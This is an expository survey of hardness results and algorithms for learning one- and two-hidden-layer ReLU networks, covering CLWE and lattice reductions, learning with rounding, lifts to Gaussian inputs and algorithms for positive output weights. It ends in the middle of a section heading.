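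Let φ be the zigzag function with period 1 that rises with slope 1 from −1/4 to 1/4 and falls with slope −1 from 1/4 to 3/4. If γ(w·x) = 7.32 and the noise e is 0.001, the CLWE label z is 7.321 mod 1 = 0.321. Then φ(z) = 0.179, while the periodic neuron's exact output is φ(7.32) = 0.18. In general, anyone with the CLWE samples can compute φ(z) without knowing w. Because φ has period 1, φ(z) equals φ(γ(w·x) + e). And because φ never changes faster than its argument (it is *1-Lipschitz*), this differs from the neuron's exact output by at most |e|.

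However, the error in the new label depends on x. It equals e where the zigzag rises and −e where it falls, and it behaves differently near the corners. Song, Zadik and Bruna therefore proved hardness for learners that must tolerate *adversarial noise*, meaning arbitrary errors up to a given size. They remark that the proof only requires the learner to tolerate this particular x-dependent error.

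Their main example of φ was the cosine, which a ReLU network can approximate but not match exactly. Adversarial noise can include the approximation error, so their result also applies to networks with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues object that the difficulty might then come from the adversarial noise rather than the networks.

### Hiding the error under Gaussian noise

Li and colleagues deal with this by adding extra Gaussian noise to each label, with a standard deviation σ much larger than β. If two Gaussians with standard deviation σ have means that differ by |e|, no test can tell which one a single draw came from with an advantage above |e|/(2σ). Averaged over e, this is about 0.4β/σ. The chance that a learner succeeds after seeing m examples therefore differs by at most 0.4mβ/σ from what it would be if the labels were exact outputs plus independent Gaussian noise.

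For a learner that uses a million examples with σ = 0.01, noise of β = 10⁻¹⁰ in the CLWE samples keeps this change below half a percentage point. But smaller noise makes the factor in the lattice problem larger. With n = 10,000, n/β is 10¹⁴. A learner that uses more examples requires a smaller β. Since a polynomial-time learner may use any polynomial number of examples, the proof has to assume that GapSVP is hard for every polynomial factor.

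The masking argument would not work as well for an approximation to the periodic neuron, because the approximation error could be too large to hide. But ReLUs can reproduce the zigzag exactly on a bounded interval, as they do in the network for parities. For a whole number R, Li and colleagues use the sum

max(0, t + R) − 2·max(0, t + R − ¼) + 2·max(0, t + R − ¾) − 2·max(0, t + R − 1¼) + … − max(0, t − R).

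The sum starts at t = −R with slope 1. Each later term changes the slope by 2, except the last, which brings it to 0 at t = R. The sum equals φ(t) between −R and R and is 0 elsewhere. It has two ReLUs for each of the 2R periods and two for the ends, or 4R + 2 in all.

Substituting γ(w·x) for t gives a network with one hidden layer, whose units all have the same weight vector γw and differ only in their biases. For n = 10,000, the smallest frequency that Bruna and colleagues' theorem allows is γ = 200. The projection w·x almost always lies between −5 and 5, so γ(w·x) lies between −1,000 and 1,000. This range contains 2,000 periods, and the network needs 4,002 ReLUs.

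A learner with many millions of examples would see a few inputs outside the range, where the network and the zigzag disagree. Extending the range to ±8 leaves out about one input in 10¹⁵ and takes 6,402 ReLUs. The range has to grow slightly faster than √(log n) to make the disagreement negligible for every polynomial number of examples.

### Testing the learner on fresh samples

Suppose an efficient algorithm weakly learns these networks. The following procedure then solves CLWE:

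1. Apply φ to every label and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Give the learner some of the resulting examples, and take its hypothesis h.
3. Measure the average squared error of h on the remaining examples.
4. Generate new examples with labels that are independent of the inputs, by applying φ to uniformly random numbers and adding the same kind of noise. Measure the average squared error of h on these as well.
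5. Answer "CLWE" if h does noticeably better on the real examples than on the generated ones.

If the samples come from CLWE, they look to the learner like noisy outputs of a network in the class, so h has lower error than the best constant guess. If the original labels are random, the examples in steps 3 and 4 have the same distribution, and the two errors differ only by chance.

The zigzag's outputs have a variance of 1/48, or about 0.021. Testing a learner that reduced the squared error by only 0.001 would take somewhat more than a million fresh examples, because the number needed grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the improvement. As in the pseudorandom-function argument, the learner can be improper.

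The resulting theorem concerns one-hidden-layer ReLU networks whose width grows faster than √(n log n). The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels have Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ can be any inverse polynomial in n. A polynomial-time algorithm that weakly learns these networks would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial approximation factor.

The theorem rules out methods that the correlational bounds left open, such as squaring the labels, computing eigenvectors or solving equations from individual examples. It also rules out combinations of these methods that nobody has thought of yet. But the theorem needs noise and an unproven assumption, which Diakonikolas and colleagues' bound does not, and its networks are wider.

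The problem is hard even though the data contain enough information to solve it. Song, Zadik and Bruna describe an algorithm that tries a fine grid of directions and counts how many examples are consistent with each one. It learns a cosine neuron from a number of examples proportional to n·log(γ/β), where β is now a bound on the label error, even if that error is a small constant. But the grid has exponentially many directions, so the search takes exponential time. Once w is known, learning the rest of the function is a one-dimensional problem.

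### Attacks on the lattice assumption in 2026

Schneier (2024) observed in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had tried for decades to break lattice systems with classical computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks. The quantum form of the assumption has therefore been tested less, and it was challenged twice in 2026.

In the summer, Simon (2026) claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* to have an algorithm that would also solve LWE and approximate shortest vectors within polynomial factors. If the claim had been right, Li and colleagues' theorem would no longer have been evidence of hardness, because the quantum algorithm that it derives from a learner would have existed without one. Later in August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve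 DCP* that the algorithm cannot work. Bernstein (2026) pointed to their computer-checked proof that the computation that Simon's algorithm needs, divided by its probability of success, is at least 2^(n/9). Simon wrote that he was evaluating the refutation.

On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *structured* lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptosystems more efficient (The Block, *A complete nothingburger*, 2026). The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial, and Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured lattices, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, which reports on a review by outside cryptographers. The company says three accompanying papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's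 *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The hardness theorems for networks allow GapSVP instances on arbitrary lattices, so an attack on structured lattices doesn't affect the theorems.

An efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP would not make these networks learnable on ordinary computers. The reductions from lattice problems to LWE and from LWE to CLWE are classical, so an efficient classical learner would still give an efficient classical algorithm for GapSVP. The relevant assumption for whether present-day training can succeed is therefore that no efficient classical algorithm solves GapSVP.

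### Lattice reduction when labels are almost exact

The theorem requires noise in the labels. Song, Zadik and Bruna showed that this noise is necessary for the cosine neuron, because their polynomial-time algorithm recovers the hidden direction, up to sign, from n + 1 examples if the errors are at most exp(−(n log n)³).

Without noise, the label cos(2πγ(w·x)) gives the distance from γ(w·x) to the nearest whole number, but not which whole number that is or which side of it γ(w·x) lies on. Given both for every example, a learner could find w by solving linear equations.

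To find them, the algorithm uses the fact that any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent. In one dimension, two examples are enough. Suppose γw = 3.7 and the inputs are 1.3 and 0.9. The products are 4.81 and 3.33, so the labels reveal the distances 0.19 and 0.33. Since 0.9 × 1.3 − 1.3 × 0.9 = 0, the products must satisfy 0.9 × 4.81 − 1.3 × 3.33 = 0. Writing them as 5 − 0.19 and 3 + 0.33 turns this into

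−0.171 + 5 × 0.9 − 0.429 − 3 × 1.3 = 0.

The learner can calculate 0.171 = 0.9 × 0.19 and 0.429 = 1.3 × 0.33. It then looks for small whole-number coefficients that make a weighted sum of the four known numbers equal 0. The correct coefficients give the missing whole numbers, 5 and 3, and the missing signs.

With so few digits, accidental solutions also exist. For instance, 2 × 0.171 + 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.429 − 3 × 1.3 = 0, and the coefficients are smaller. More digits make such accidents rarer. In n dimensions there are 2n + 2 known numbers, and if each has N correct bits, accidental solutions typically have coefficients of at least about 2^(N/2n). With N = n³, this bound is 2^(n²/2).

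Searching for small coefficients is a shortest-vector problem in a lattice. LLL may return a vector 2^O(n) times longer than the shortest one, but it still finds the correct solution here because the accidental solutions are longer by a far larger factor. Noise removes this gap when it limits the labels' accuracy to an inverse polynomial in n, because the labels then have only O(log n) correct bits and accidental solutions are as short as the correct one.

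Li and colleagues also extended their theorem to much smaller noise. For any constant η between 0 and 1/2, the networks remain hard to learn with noise of 2^(−n^η), under the stronger assumption that GapSVP is hard to approximate within certain subexponential factors. With η = 1/3, an efficient learner would give an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates GapSVP within a factor of 2^O(√m) on m-dimensional lattices, where m is of order n^(2/3). No known polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor close to this. Song, Zadik and Bruna had conjectured in 2021 that learning remains hard at such noise levels.

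This does not rule out a learner that works only when the noise is even smaller. Li and colleagues are unsure such a brittle method would be useful in practice, because real data always contain some noise. For LLL, the precision required supports their doubt. The guarantee for the cosine neuron requires labels that are correct to about 5,300 decimal digits at n = 10, and to about 42 million at n = 100. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16, so rounding alone would make the labels far too inaccurate for the guarantee to apply, though the guarantee may be pessimistic. Running time is also a problem, since Song, Zadik and Bruna's bound for LLL grows as n⁶ times the cube of the number of bits, which is n¹⁵ for n³ bits.

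A method that learns these networks from exact labels, and still works when every label has an error of, say, n⁻¹⁰, would also learn them from noisy labels, which the theorem rules out. Gradient descent and methods based on moments normally tolerate errors of this size. So under the assumption, they fail on the hard networks even when the labels are exact.

But a brittle method can still be useful. Gaussian elimination is also brittle, yet it works well on parities with exact labels, and a bit is easy to record exactly. Labels also have no measurement error when another program produces them, as when a network is trained to imitate an existing one, although the program still rounds them.

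The argument about practical value also doesn't settle whether one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from exact labels. The LLL algorithm for cosine neurons doesn't show that these networks are easy to learn, because it doesn't learn the whole class. But the zigzag used in the hardness proof has a weakness similar to that of cosine neurons. If the exact output is v, then γ(w·x) is an unknown whole number plus either v or ½ − v, which again leads to a search for small whole-number coefficients. A hardness proof for noise-free labels will probably need target functions that reveal less about the hidden projection.

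## Does the hardness remain when the labels carry no noise?

For Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, Li and colleagues' lattice theorem and Goel and colleagues' bound for all statistical queries both need noisy labels. The bounds for exact labels cover only correlational queries. This leaves open whether the difficulty comes from the networks or the noise.

### What an exact label reveals

A parity's label is a single bit, so a learner needs about 100 examples to identify a parity of 100 bits. An exact real-valued label can contain much more information. Among 10³⁰ of the cosine targets cos(2πw·x) that Shamir studied, with no two vectors w equal or opposite, one exact example with Gaussian x almost surely identifies the target. This is because the targets with vectors u and v give the same output only if (u − v)·x or (u + v)·x is a whole number, which has probability zero for Gaussian x.

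Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this into a statistical-query algorithm for any finite family whose members almost never agree. The learner assigns the members evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Its query takes an input x and a label y, finds the member that outputs y at x, and returns that member's number. The result is the same for every x, so the average is the target's number. With a tolerance of 0.005, each answer narrows the candidates to about 1% of them, and the learner spaces those evenly over the interval again for the next query. About 15 queries are enough for 10³⁰ functions.

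Evaluating such a query may be infeasible, because it means searching the whole family for a function that passes through a given point. But statistical-query lower bounds count only queries, not the computation needed to evaluate them, so no such bound can hold for a family of this kind. Vempala and Wilmes therefore proved their lower bounds only for correlational queries, queries whose value changes gradually with the label, and labels with added Gaussian noise. According to Chen and colleagues, it became conventional wisdom that a bound for all statistical queries requires noise.

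The argument doesn't apply to functions that output bits. Two different parities agree on half of all inputs, so a single label often can't distinguish them. One way to prove hardness for exact real-valued labels is therefore to start from a hard Boolean function and build a network that takes Gaussian inputs and whose outputs reveal no more than the Boolean labels do.

### From random bits to Gaussian inputs

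Daniely and Vardi found such a construction, usually called a *lift*. Chen and colleagues give a simplified version that starts from a network f whose inputs are uniformly random bits and whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

An example (x, y) with y = f(x) is easy to convert into one with a Gaussian input. For each bit of x, we draw the absolute value of a standard normal variable, keep it positive if the bit is 1, and negate it if the bit is 0. The resulting vector z has exactly the standard Gaussian distribution, and its signs encode x. So y = g(z), where g recovers x from the signs of z and applies f.

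But a ReLU network can't compute this function, because the network's output is continuous and the sign jumps at 0. It can only approximate the sign with a ramp r(t), which is 0 for t ≤ −δ, 1 for t ≥ δ, and a straight line in between. If the weights could be exponentially large, the ramp could be so steep that no efficient learner would draw an input on it. With weights of polynomial size, the learner will draw many. For 100 coordinates and δ = 0.001, about 8% of inputs have at least one coordinate on a ramp. On those inputs, the network's output depends on what f does at values between 0 and 1, and someone who knows only y can't compute it.

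Daniely and Vardi's solution is to switch the network off near the ramps. Let b(t) be a bump that equals 1 for |t| ≤ δ, falls in a straight line to 0 at |t| = 2δ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The lifted network is

F(z) = max(0, f(r(z₁), …, r(zₙ)) − b(z₁) − … − b(zₙ)).

There are three cases:

- If every coordinate is at least 2δ away from 0, all ramps give the correct bits and all bumps are 0, so F(z) = y.
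- If some coordinate is within δ of 0, its bump subtracts 1, which is at least as much as f can output, so F(z) = 0. (If f can exceed 1 between bit vectors, larger bumps have the same effect.)
- Otherwise, the ramps still give the correct bits but some bumps are partly on, so F(z) is y minus the bumps, or 0 if that is negative.

In every case, F(z) = max(0, y − b(z₁) − … − b(zₙ)). Anyone with the example (x, y) can compute F(z) without knowing f. Suppose δ = 0.01, x = (1, 0) and y = 1. If the random sizes are 0.73 and 1.21, the new input is (0.73, −1.21) and its label is 1. If the second size is 0.015 instead, its bump is ½ and the label is ½. If it is 0.004, the label is 0.

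A learner for the lifted networks would therefore also learn the original functions. Chen and colleagues calculate that a learner with an average squared error of 1/64 on the Gaussian inputs yields a predictor for the bits with error 1/16. By comparison, guessing 1/2 for every 0/1 label gives an error of 1/4.

The lift adds one layer of ReLUs before f, for the ramps and bumps, and one after it, for the outer maximum. Daniely and Vardi apply it to functions with one hidden layer, which they get from local pseudorandom generators, so the lifted networks have three layers of ReLUs. They count only two hidden layers because they treat the last ReLU as the output unit.

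Their original version cuts each coordinate at a negative threshold, not at 0. The functions take lists of positions, with each position encoded as a slice of n bits containing exactly one 0. Uniformly random bits almost never have this form, so they choose the threshold so that a coordinate falls below it with probability 1/n. For n = 1,000, the threshold is about −3.09. The lifted network outputs 0 on any input that doesn't encode a list.

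If local pseudorandom generators exist, then for every ε > 0 no efficient algorithm learns networks of this depth with n^ε hidden units from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Like Daniely and Vardi's result for biased bits, this theorem doesn't rule out weak learning.

### Merging two layers

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers to two. Their method works when the original function has the form f(x) = σ(h(x)), where h is a weighted sum that takes only polynomially many values, all whole numbers. For a parity, h counts the 1s in the hidden subset, and σ says whether the count is odd. Such a function can be written as

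f(x) = Σ σ(t)·[h(x) = t],

where the sum runs over all possible values t and the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise.

In Daniely and Vardi's lift, one layer computes f from the bits and another sets the output to 0 when needed. Chen and colleagues replace both with a single layer that does both jobs for each value of t separately. This requires a one-hidden-layer network G that takes the bumps s₁, …, sₙ and the difference u = h − t. G must output 0 if u is a nonzero integer, and also if any bump is 1, whatever u is.

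With two coordinates, we can write G out. Let

ψ(s₁, s₂; u) = max(0, u − s₁ + s₂) + max(0, u + s₁ − s₂) − max(0, 2u).

If u is 1 or more, all three terms are active and cancel. If u is −1 or less, all three are 0. So ψ vanishes at every whole number except 0, where it equals |s₁ − s₂|. Now combine copies of ψ in which some of the bumps are set to 1:

G = ½[ψ(1, s₂; u) + ψ(s₁, 1; u) − ψ(s₁, s₂; u) − ψ(1, 1; u)].

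If s₁ = 1, the first term cancels the third and the second cancels the fourth, and the same happens for s₂. At u = 0, G equals 1 minus the larger of the two bumps, so it is 1 when both coordinates are far from 0 and falls to 0 as either approaches a ramp.

With n coordinates, this pattern needs 2ⁿ copies of ψ. Chen and colleagues shorten it by making the ramps so narrow that an input almost never has more than m coordinates on them, where m grows very slowly with n. The gadget then has to switch off correctly only when between one and m bumps are fully on. This takes at most about n^(2m) ReLUs, which is still slightly more than polynomial in n. They therefore append irrelevant Gaussian coordinates until there are nᵐ of them, which makes the network's size polynomial in the new number of inputs.

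Unlike the two-coordinate version, the shorter gadget outputs 0 when all the bumps are 0, so the lifted network is 0 unless at least one coordinate lies close to a ramp. The fraction of inputs with such a coordinate is tiny, though still inverse polynomial in the padded dimension, so a predictor that always outputs 0 is already quite accurate. The theorems for two hidden layers therefore rule out learning to a sufficiently small inverse-polynomial error, but not learning a rough approximation.

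### A bound for all statistical queries

The lift also works for statistical-query learners, which receive only averages. Suppose such a learner for the lifted networks requests the average of some function q(z, F(z)). For a given example (x, y), we can compute the average of q over the random sizes that turn x into z. This average is a function of x and y alone, and a query for its mean over the original bits answers the learner's query up to a small error. Each query about lifted networks therefore requires one query about functions of bits, at half the tolerance.

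If the functions are parities of n bits, the learner needs a number of queries proportional to 2ⁿτ². Chen and colleagues use padding to conclude that any statistical-query algorithm for two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of polynomial size needs more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than every inverse polynomial. This holds for Gaussian inputs and exact labels, without unproven assumptions. They describe it as the first such bound for ReLU networks of any depth.

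The query that Vempala and Wilmes described doesn't work on this family. If two parities agree on the signs of z, their lifted networks give z the same label, so a label rarely identifies a single network.

The proof works for any distribution with independent coordinates that aren't too concentrated around single values. It doesn't depend on Gaussian symmetry, unlike the cancellation arguments for one hidden layer.

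Chen and colleagues call the parity proof "somewhat unconvincing" because an algorithm that uses individual examples can learn these networks. The algorithm keeps only the examples whose label is y times a known positive factor, divides their labels by that factor, and reads the bits off the signs. This gives exact parity examples, from which Gaussian elimination recovers the parity. Chen and colleagues therefore give another proof that starts from functions believed to be hard for every efficient algorithm.

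### Learning with rounding

Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen introduced *learning with rounding* (LWR) in 2012 as a version of LWE without random errors. There are two moduli p < q and a secret vector w of n whole numbers modulo q. The label of an input x is

(1/p)·round((p/q)·(w·x mod q)),

where the rounded number counts modulo p. The problem is to distinguish such labels on uniformly random inputs from labels chosen at random.

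With q = 17, p = 4 and the secret w = (3, 5) from the toy LWE system, the input x = (2, 7) gives w·x = 7 modulo 17. Since 7 × 4/17 is about 1.65, which rounds to 2, the label is 2/4. The products 8, 9 and 10 would also give this label, so the learner can infer only that the product is between 7 and 10. Rounding therefore hides the exact product, as the errors do in LWE, but the same input always gets the same label, so the labels are exact values of a function.

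LWR functions have the form the two-layer lift requires. Before reduction modulo q, w·x is a whole number between 0 and about q²n, and the label depends only on that number. A network with one hidden layer can compute the label using a number of ReLUs proportional to q²n, so q must be polynomial in n. To supply inputs modulo q, the lift divides the real line into q intervals of equal probability instead of using signs. For q = 4, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

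Chen and colleagues use LWR to prove two results about exact labels:

- An efficient learner for two-hidden-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs would give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for LWR with polynomial modulus. The time is more than polynomial because of the padding, but it can be as close to polynomial as one likes.
- An efficient learner for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on uniformly random bits would give a polynomial-time algorithm for LWR. No lift is needed, because the inputs of LWR are already uniform and can be written in binary.

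Unlike parities with exact labels, LWR functions should be hard even for learners that use individual examples.

The weak point is the evidence that LWR is hard. A natural way to base its hardness on LWE is to round LWE's labels so that the errors disappear. An error of at most B can change the rounded value only if w·x lies within B of a border between two rounding intervals, which happens with probability about 2Bp/q. To remove the errors from all m labels, q must be larger than about mBp. The best reduction that Chen and colleagues cite has the same requirement, so the modulus must grow with the number of examples. But a polynomial-time learner may use any polynomial number of examples, while the size of the network fixes q in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore have to assume directly that LWR is hard with a polynomial modulus and no limit on examples. Cryptographers conjecture that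 it is as hard as worst-case lattice problems, and several proposed post-quantum cryptosystems rely on LWR or its variants.

### Learners that choose their own inputs

Noise-free labels are natural when a learner can query an existing network on inputs of its choice, as when someone tries to copy a deployed model through its public interface. Chen and colleagues mention an efficient algorithm from 2021 that learns any one-hidden-layer ReLU network from such queries, so the hardness results for random examples don't carry over.

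For deeper networks, Chen and colleagues combine Daniely and Vardi's original lift with pseudorandom functions, which remain secure when an attacker chooses the inputs. To label a real vector z chosen by the learner, the reduction queries the pseudorandom function at the signs of z and subtracts the bumps. If networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions, then networks with L + 2 hidden layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs, even when the learner can query labels at inputs it chooses.

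The shallowest pseudorandom functions from a widely believed assumption use threshold circuits with four levels, which gives hardness for networks with six hidden layers. The assumption, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is that in certain groups, someone who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ can't efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. A quantum computer could do this efficiently, but Chen and colleagues also get hardness from LWE, for some larger constant number of layers.

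### Worst-case lattices without noise

In November 2026, Chen Qian claimed to have removed the weak point of the LWR results. *Information Loss Is All You Need* replaces LWR with *learning with algebraic rounding*, which rounds a whole block of products at once. Each input is a uniformly random matrix modulo q, and multiplying it by the secret gives a block of d numbers. A fixed matrix then mixes these numbers. The label is the sum, modulo q, of the mixed numbers after each is divided by q and rounded down.

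In a toy version with q = d = 3, suppose the products are (2, 1, 2). Mixing turns a block (u₁, u₂, u₃) into (u₁ + u₃, u₂ − u₁ + u₃, u₃ − u₂), so the products become (4, 1, 1). Dividing each entry by 3 and rounding down gives (1, 0, 0), so the label is 1.

The proof starts from LWE and applies random maps that make the errors almost uniformly distributed over all blocks with label 0. The maps don't depend on the errors, which the reduction cannot see, and they leave the inputs exactly uniform. Any block is the sum of a block with label 0 and a shift that determines the label, so the mapped errors can be absorbed into the rounding. The proof therefore doesn't need the original errors to be small enough to leave the rounding unchanged. If a learner uses more examples, the maps have to be more accurate and take longer to sample, but the modulus stays the same.

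The claim is that an efficient learner for polynomial-size networks with two hidden layers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP, and for finding short sets of independent vectors, on arbitrary lattices. The inputs are uniform on a finite grid and the labels are exact. The approximation factor is about q, which is polynomial in the lattice dimension. The learner can be improper, can run on a quantum computer, and only has to reach an average squared error of 1/100.

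If the proof is correct, noise-free hardness would follow from the same kind of worst-case assumption that Li and colleagues' theorem uses, without assuming that LWR is hard. But Qian doesn't prove that ordinary LWR is hard, and the networks have one more hidden layer than those Chen and colleagues get from LWR on uniform bits. The result also doesn't cover Gaussian inputs, though Daniely and Vardi's lift should extend it to them by adding layers.

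The constants are far too large to be practical. With a secret of 100 numbers, q would exceed 10¹³³ and a single input would contain more than 10³²⁰ numbers. Qian attributes the large exponents to coarse bounds that simplify the proof. The size of the exponents doesn't affect a theorem about polynomial time.

The more important reservation is that this is a new preprint by a single author, with a proof well over 100 pages long. Qian provides a computer-checked proof only of the theorem on how close the transformed errors come to the required distribution, not of the theorem about learning networks. The checked proof also takes the complexity of the sampling procedure as given. An AI system wrote all of the project's own code. Qian checked that the main formal statement matches the paper's and that the code compiles without gaps or extra axioms, but did not compare the formal proof with the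 written one.

### The results by depth, inputs and noise

The table lists the main hardness results for shallow networks. "Chosen" means that the proof selects the input distribution to make learning hard. None of these results shows that every efficient algorithm fails to learn one-hidden-layer networks from Gaussian inputs with exact labels.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Label noise | Hard for | Assumption | Source |
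|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (threshold units) | chosen | none | every efficient algorithm | worst-case lattice problems | Klivans and Sherstov |
| 1 | chosen bits | none | every efficient algorithm | local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| 1 | uniform bits | none | statistical queries | none | Kearns (parities) |
| 1 | uniform bits | none | every efficient algorithm | LWR with polynomial modulus | Chen and colleagues |
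| 1 | Gaussian | none | correlational queries | none | Goel and colleagues; Diakonikolas and colleagues |
| 1 | Gaussian | random ±1 labels | statistical queries | none | Goel and colleagues |
| 1 | Gaussian | Gaussian | every efficient algorithm | GapSVP, for quantum algorithms | Li and colleagues |
| 2 | Gaussian | none | statistical queries | none | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | Gaussian | none | every efficient algorithm | LWR, for slightly more than polynomial time | Chen and colleagues |
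| 2 | uniform grid | none | every efficient algorithm | worst-case lattice problems, for quantum algorithms | Qian (new preprint) |
| 3 (including the output ReLU) | Gaussian | none | every efficient algorithm | local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| 6 | Gaussian, plus queries of the learner's choice | none | every efficient algorithm | decisional Diffie–Hellman | Chen and colleagues |

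## Which restrictions on the weights or the inputs make learning tractable?

The one-hidden-layer networks that are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs all have output weights of both signs, and their hidden weights encode a secret. Learning becomes easy under some restrictions on the signs, the number of units, the weights or the inputs, and when the learner can query the network. But several natural restrictions help only when combined with others.

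### Positive output weights

Consider a network without biases,

f(x) = β₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + βₖ·max(0, wₖ·x),

where every βᵢ is positive and every wᵢ has length 1. The algorithm in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, from October 2026, learns such networks from Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in n, k and 1/ε together, even if some of the weight vectors almost coincide. The running times of earlier algorithms grew faster than any polynomial in k or in 1/ε.

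The algorithm first removes the linear part of the target. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the target is a linear function plus a weighted sum of the absolute values |wᵢ·x|. The average of y·x gives the linear function, so the learner only has to find each wᵢ up to sign.

It finds rough directions from moments. The average of the label times suitable polynomials of degree 2p + 2 gives, up to a known factor, a sum of *rank-one tensors*, one for each hidden unit. A tensor is a table of numbers with several indices, and it has rank one if each entry is a product of coordinates, here all from the same vector wᵢ. Combining this sum with a probe vector u turns it into an ordinary matrix:

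β₁(w₁·u)^(2p)·w₁w₁ᵀ + … + βₖ(wₖ·u)^(2p)·wₖwₖᵀ

The high power increases the relative size of the term whose weight vector is best aligned with the probe. Suppose two units have equal output weights, with w₁·u = 0.2 and w₂·u = 0.1. The first term is 4 times as large as the second for p = 1, but 1,024 times as large for p = 5, which makes the matrix's leading eigenvector almost exactly w₁. Other weight vectors close to w₁ or −w₁ are not a problem, because they contribute nearly the same matrix.

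The algorithm has no way to identify good probes in advance, so it tries many random ones. This produces a list of polynomial length that contains, for each wᵢ with a non-negligible coefficient, a vector close to it. But the useful terms are tiny, because the algorithm raises a random probe's small correlation with a given direction to a high power. With real probes, sampling errors would swamp these terms, so the algorithm uses complex probes. One possible error is proportional to the sum of the squares of the probe's coordinates. This sum is about n for a real Gaussian probe, but for a complex one the squares largely cancel, leaving a sum of order √n.

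Next, the learner refines each rough direction v. It keeps examples at random, favouring those with v·x near zero, so that the remaining inputs are still Gaussian but narrower along v by a factor γ. Once the learner rescales that coordinate, the data look like the output of a network whose weight vectors have components along v that are smaller by the same factor. If v is 8° away from wᵢ and γ = 0.01, the new weight vector is about 4° away from the direction in which v has to turn to reach wᵢ. The learner can therefore find how to move v by running the first procedure on the new data. Each round shrinks the angle by a constant factor, so the number of rounds is logarithmic in k/ε.

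Each round also produces many useless candidates, and the list would soon become too long. To test a candidate v, the learner averages the label times a polynomial of even degree p in v·x. After division by a known factor, the result is

β₁cosᵖθ₁ + … + βₖcosᵖθₖ,

where θᵢ is the angle between v and wᵢ. At degree 400, a weight vector 5° away from v contributes about 0.22βᵢ, and one 15° away contributes less than 0.000001βᵢ. The learner discards candidates with a small result, then keeps only one from each group of close neighbours, which leaves at most k. At the end, a convex regression finds the output weights.

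With negative output weights, the test can fail even at a correct direction. In the hidden-plane networks of Diakonikolas and colleagues, where the low-degree moments cancel, every low-degree test gives 0, and the matrices from the first step can be zero for the same reason. A test of high enough degree gives a nonzero result, but the required degree grows with the number of units. Since the algorithm uses only correlations with the label, the lower bounds for correlational queries rule out extending it directly to output weights of arbitrary sign.

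Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, claims essentially the same theorem and also treats labels that no positive network fits. For such labels, the learner's squared error is at most the noise variance, plus ε, plus a penalty. Up to logarithmic factors, the penalty is k³ times the squared distance from the average label to the best positive network. For ten units, a squared distance of 0.00001 could add 0.01 or more to the error. Both papers are new preprints. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* notes that the two share core techniques and even some constants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent proofs would be.

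Nobody knows whether networks with general signs and no biases can be learned from Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in n, k and 1/ε. The correlational statistical-query lower bounds don't apply to algorithms that square the labels or use individual examples, and Li and colleagues' lattice theorem covers only networks with biases and noisy labels.

### A fixed number of units

If the number of hidden units k is fixed, learning takes polynomial time even when the output weights can have either sign. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such algorithm for Gaussian inputs that needs no further assumptions on the weights. It runs in time (n/ε)^h(k), where h(k) = k^O(log² k).

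The main difficulty is that units with nearly equal weight vectors can almost cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give the example

max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x) − max(0, (u + v)·x),

which is 0 unless u·x and v·x have opposite signs. If u and v are 0.001° apart, that happens for one Gaussian input in 180,000, and a learner with 10,000 examples will probably see only zeros. So no algorithm can guarantee a small error relative to the size of the function. The theorems instead limit the sum of the absolute output weights and ask for a fixed error ε.

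Chen, Dou and colleagues' algorithm treats a group of very close units as a single unit. This works only if the units in the group are much closer to each other than to the units outside it, and there may be no single scale at which every group satisfies this. The algorithm therefore learns the groups that are clearly separated at some scale, subtracts them from the target, and repeats this on what is left; about log k stages are enough.

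*A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (2023) reduced the running time to (nk/ε)^O(k²), and Diakonikolas and Kane reduced it further to (nk/ε)^O(k). Their algorithm looks for a low-dimensional subspace W rather than individual units. It chooses W so that all moments up to a degree proportional to k are small in the directions perpendicular to W, then fits a polynomial to the projection of the inputs onto W.

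This works only if the higher moments are small in those directions too. A one-dimensional version with two units shows why they are. If Mₜ = a₁x₁ᵗ + a₂x₂ᵗ, then

Mₜ = (x₁ + x₂)·Mₜ₋₁ − x₁x₂·Mₜ₋₂,

so if two successive moments are 0, all later ones are 0 as well. With k terms, k successive zeros are enough. In practice the learner can only make the low moments small, not exactly 0, and most of the proof bounds how much the remaining errors can grow.

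All three algorithms use only correlations, and Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a lower bound of n^Ω(k) for such algorithms in 2020, so the exponent is close to the best possible for them. A polynomial running time with this exponent can still be impractical. With 100 inputs and ten units, a single moment tensor of degree 10 has 10²⁰ entries.

### Random and slightly perturbed weights

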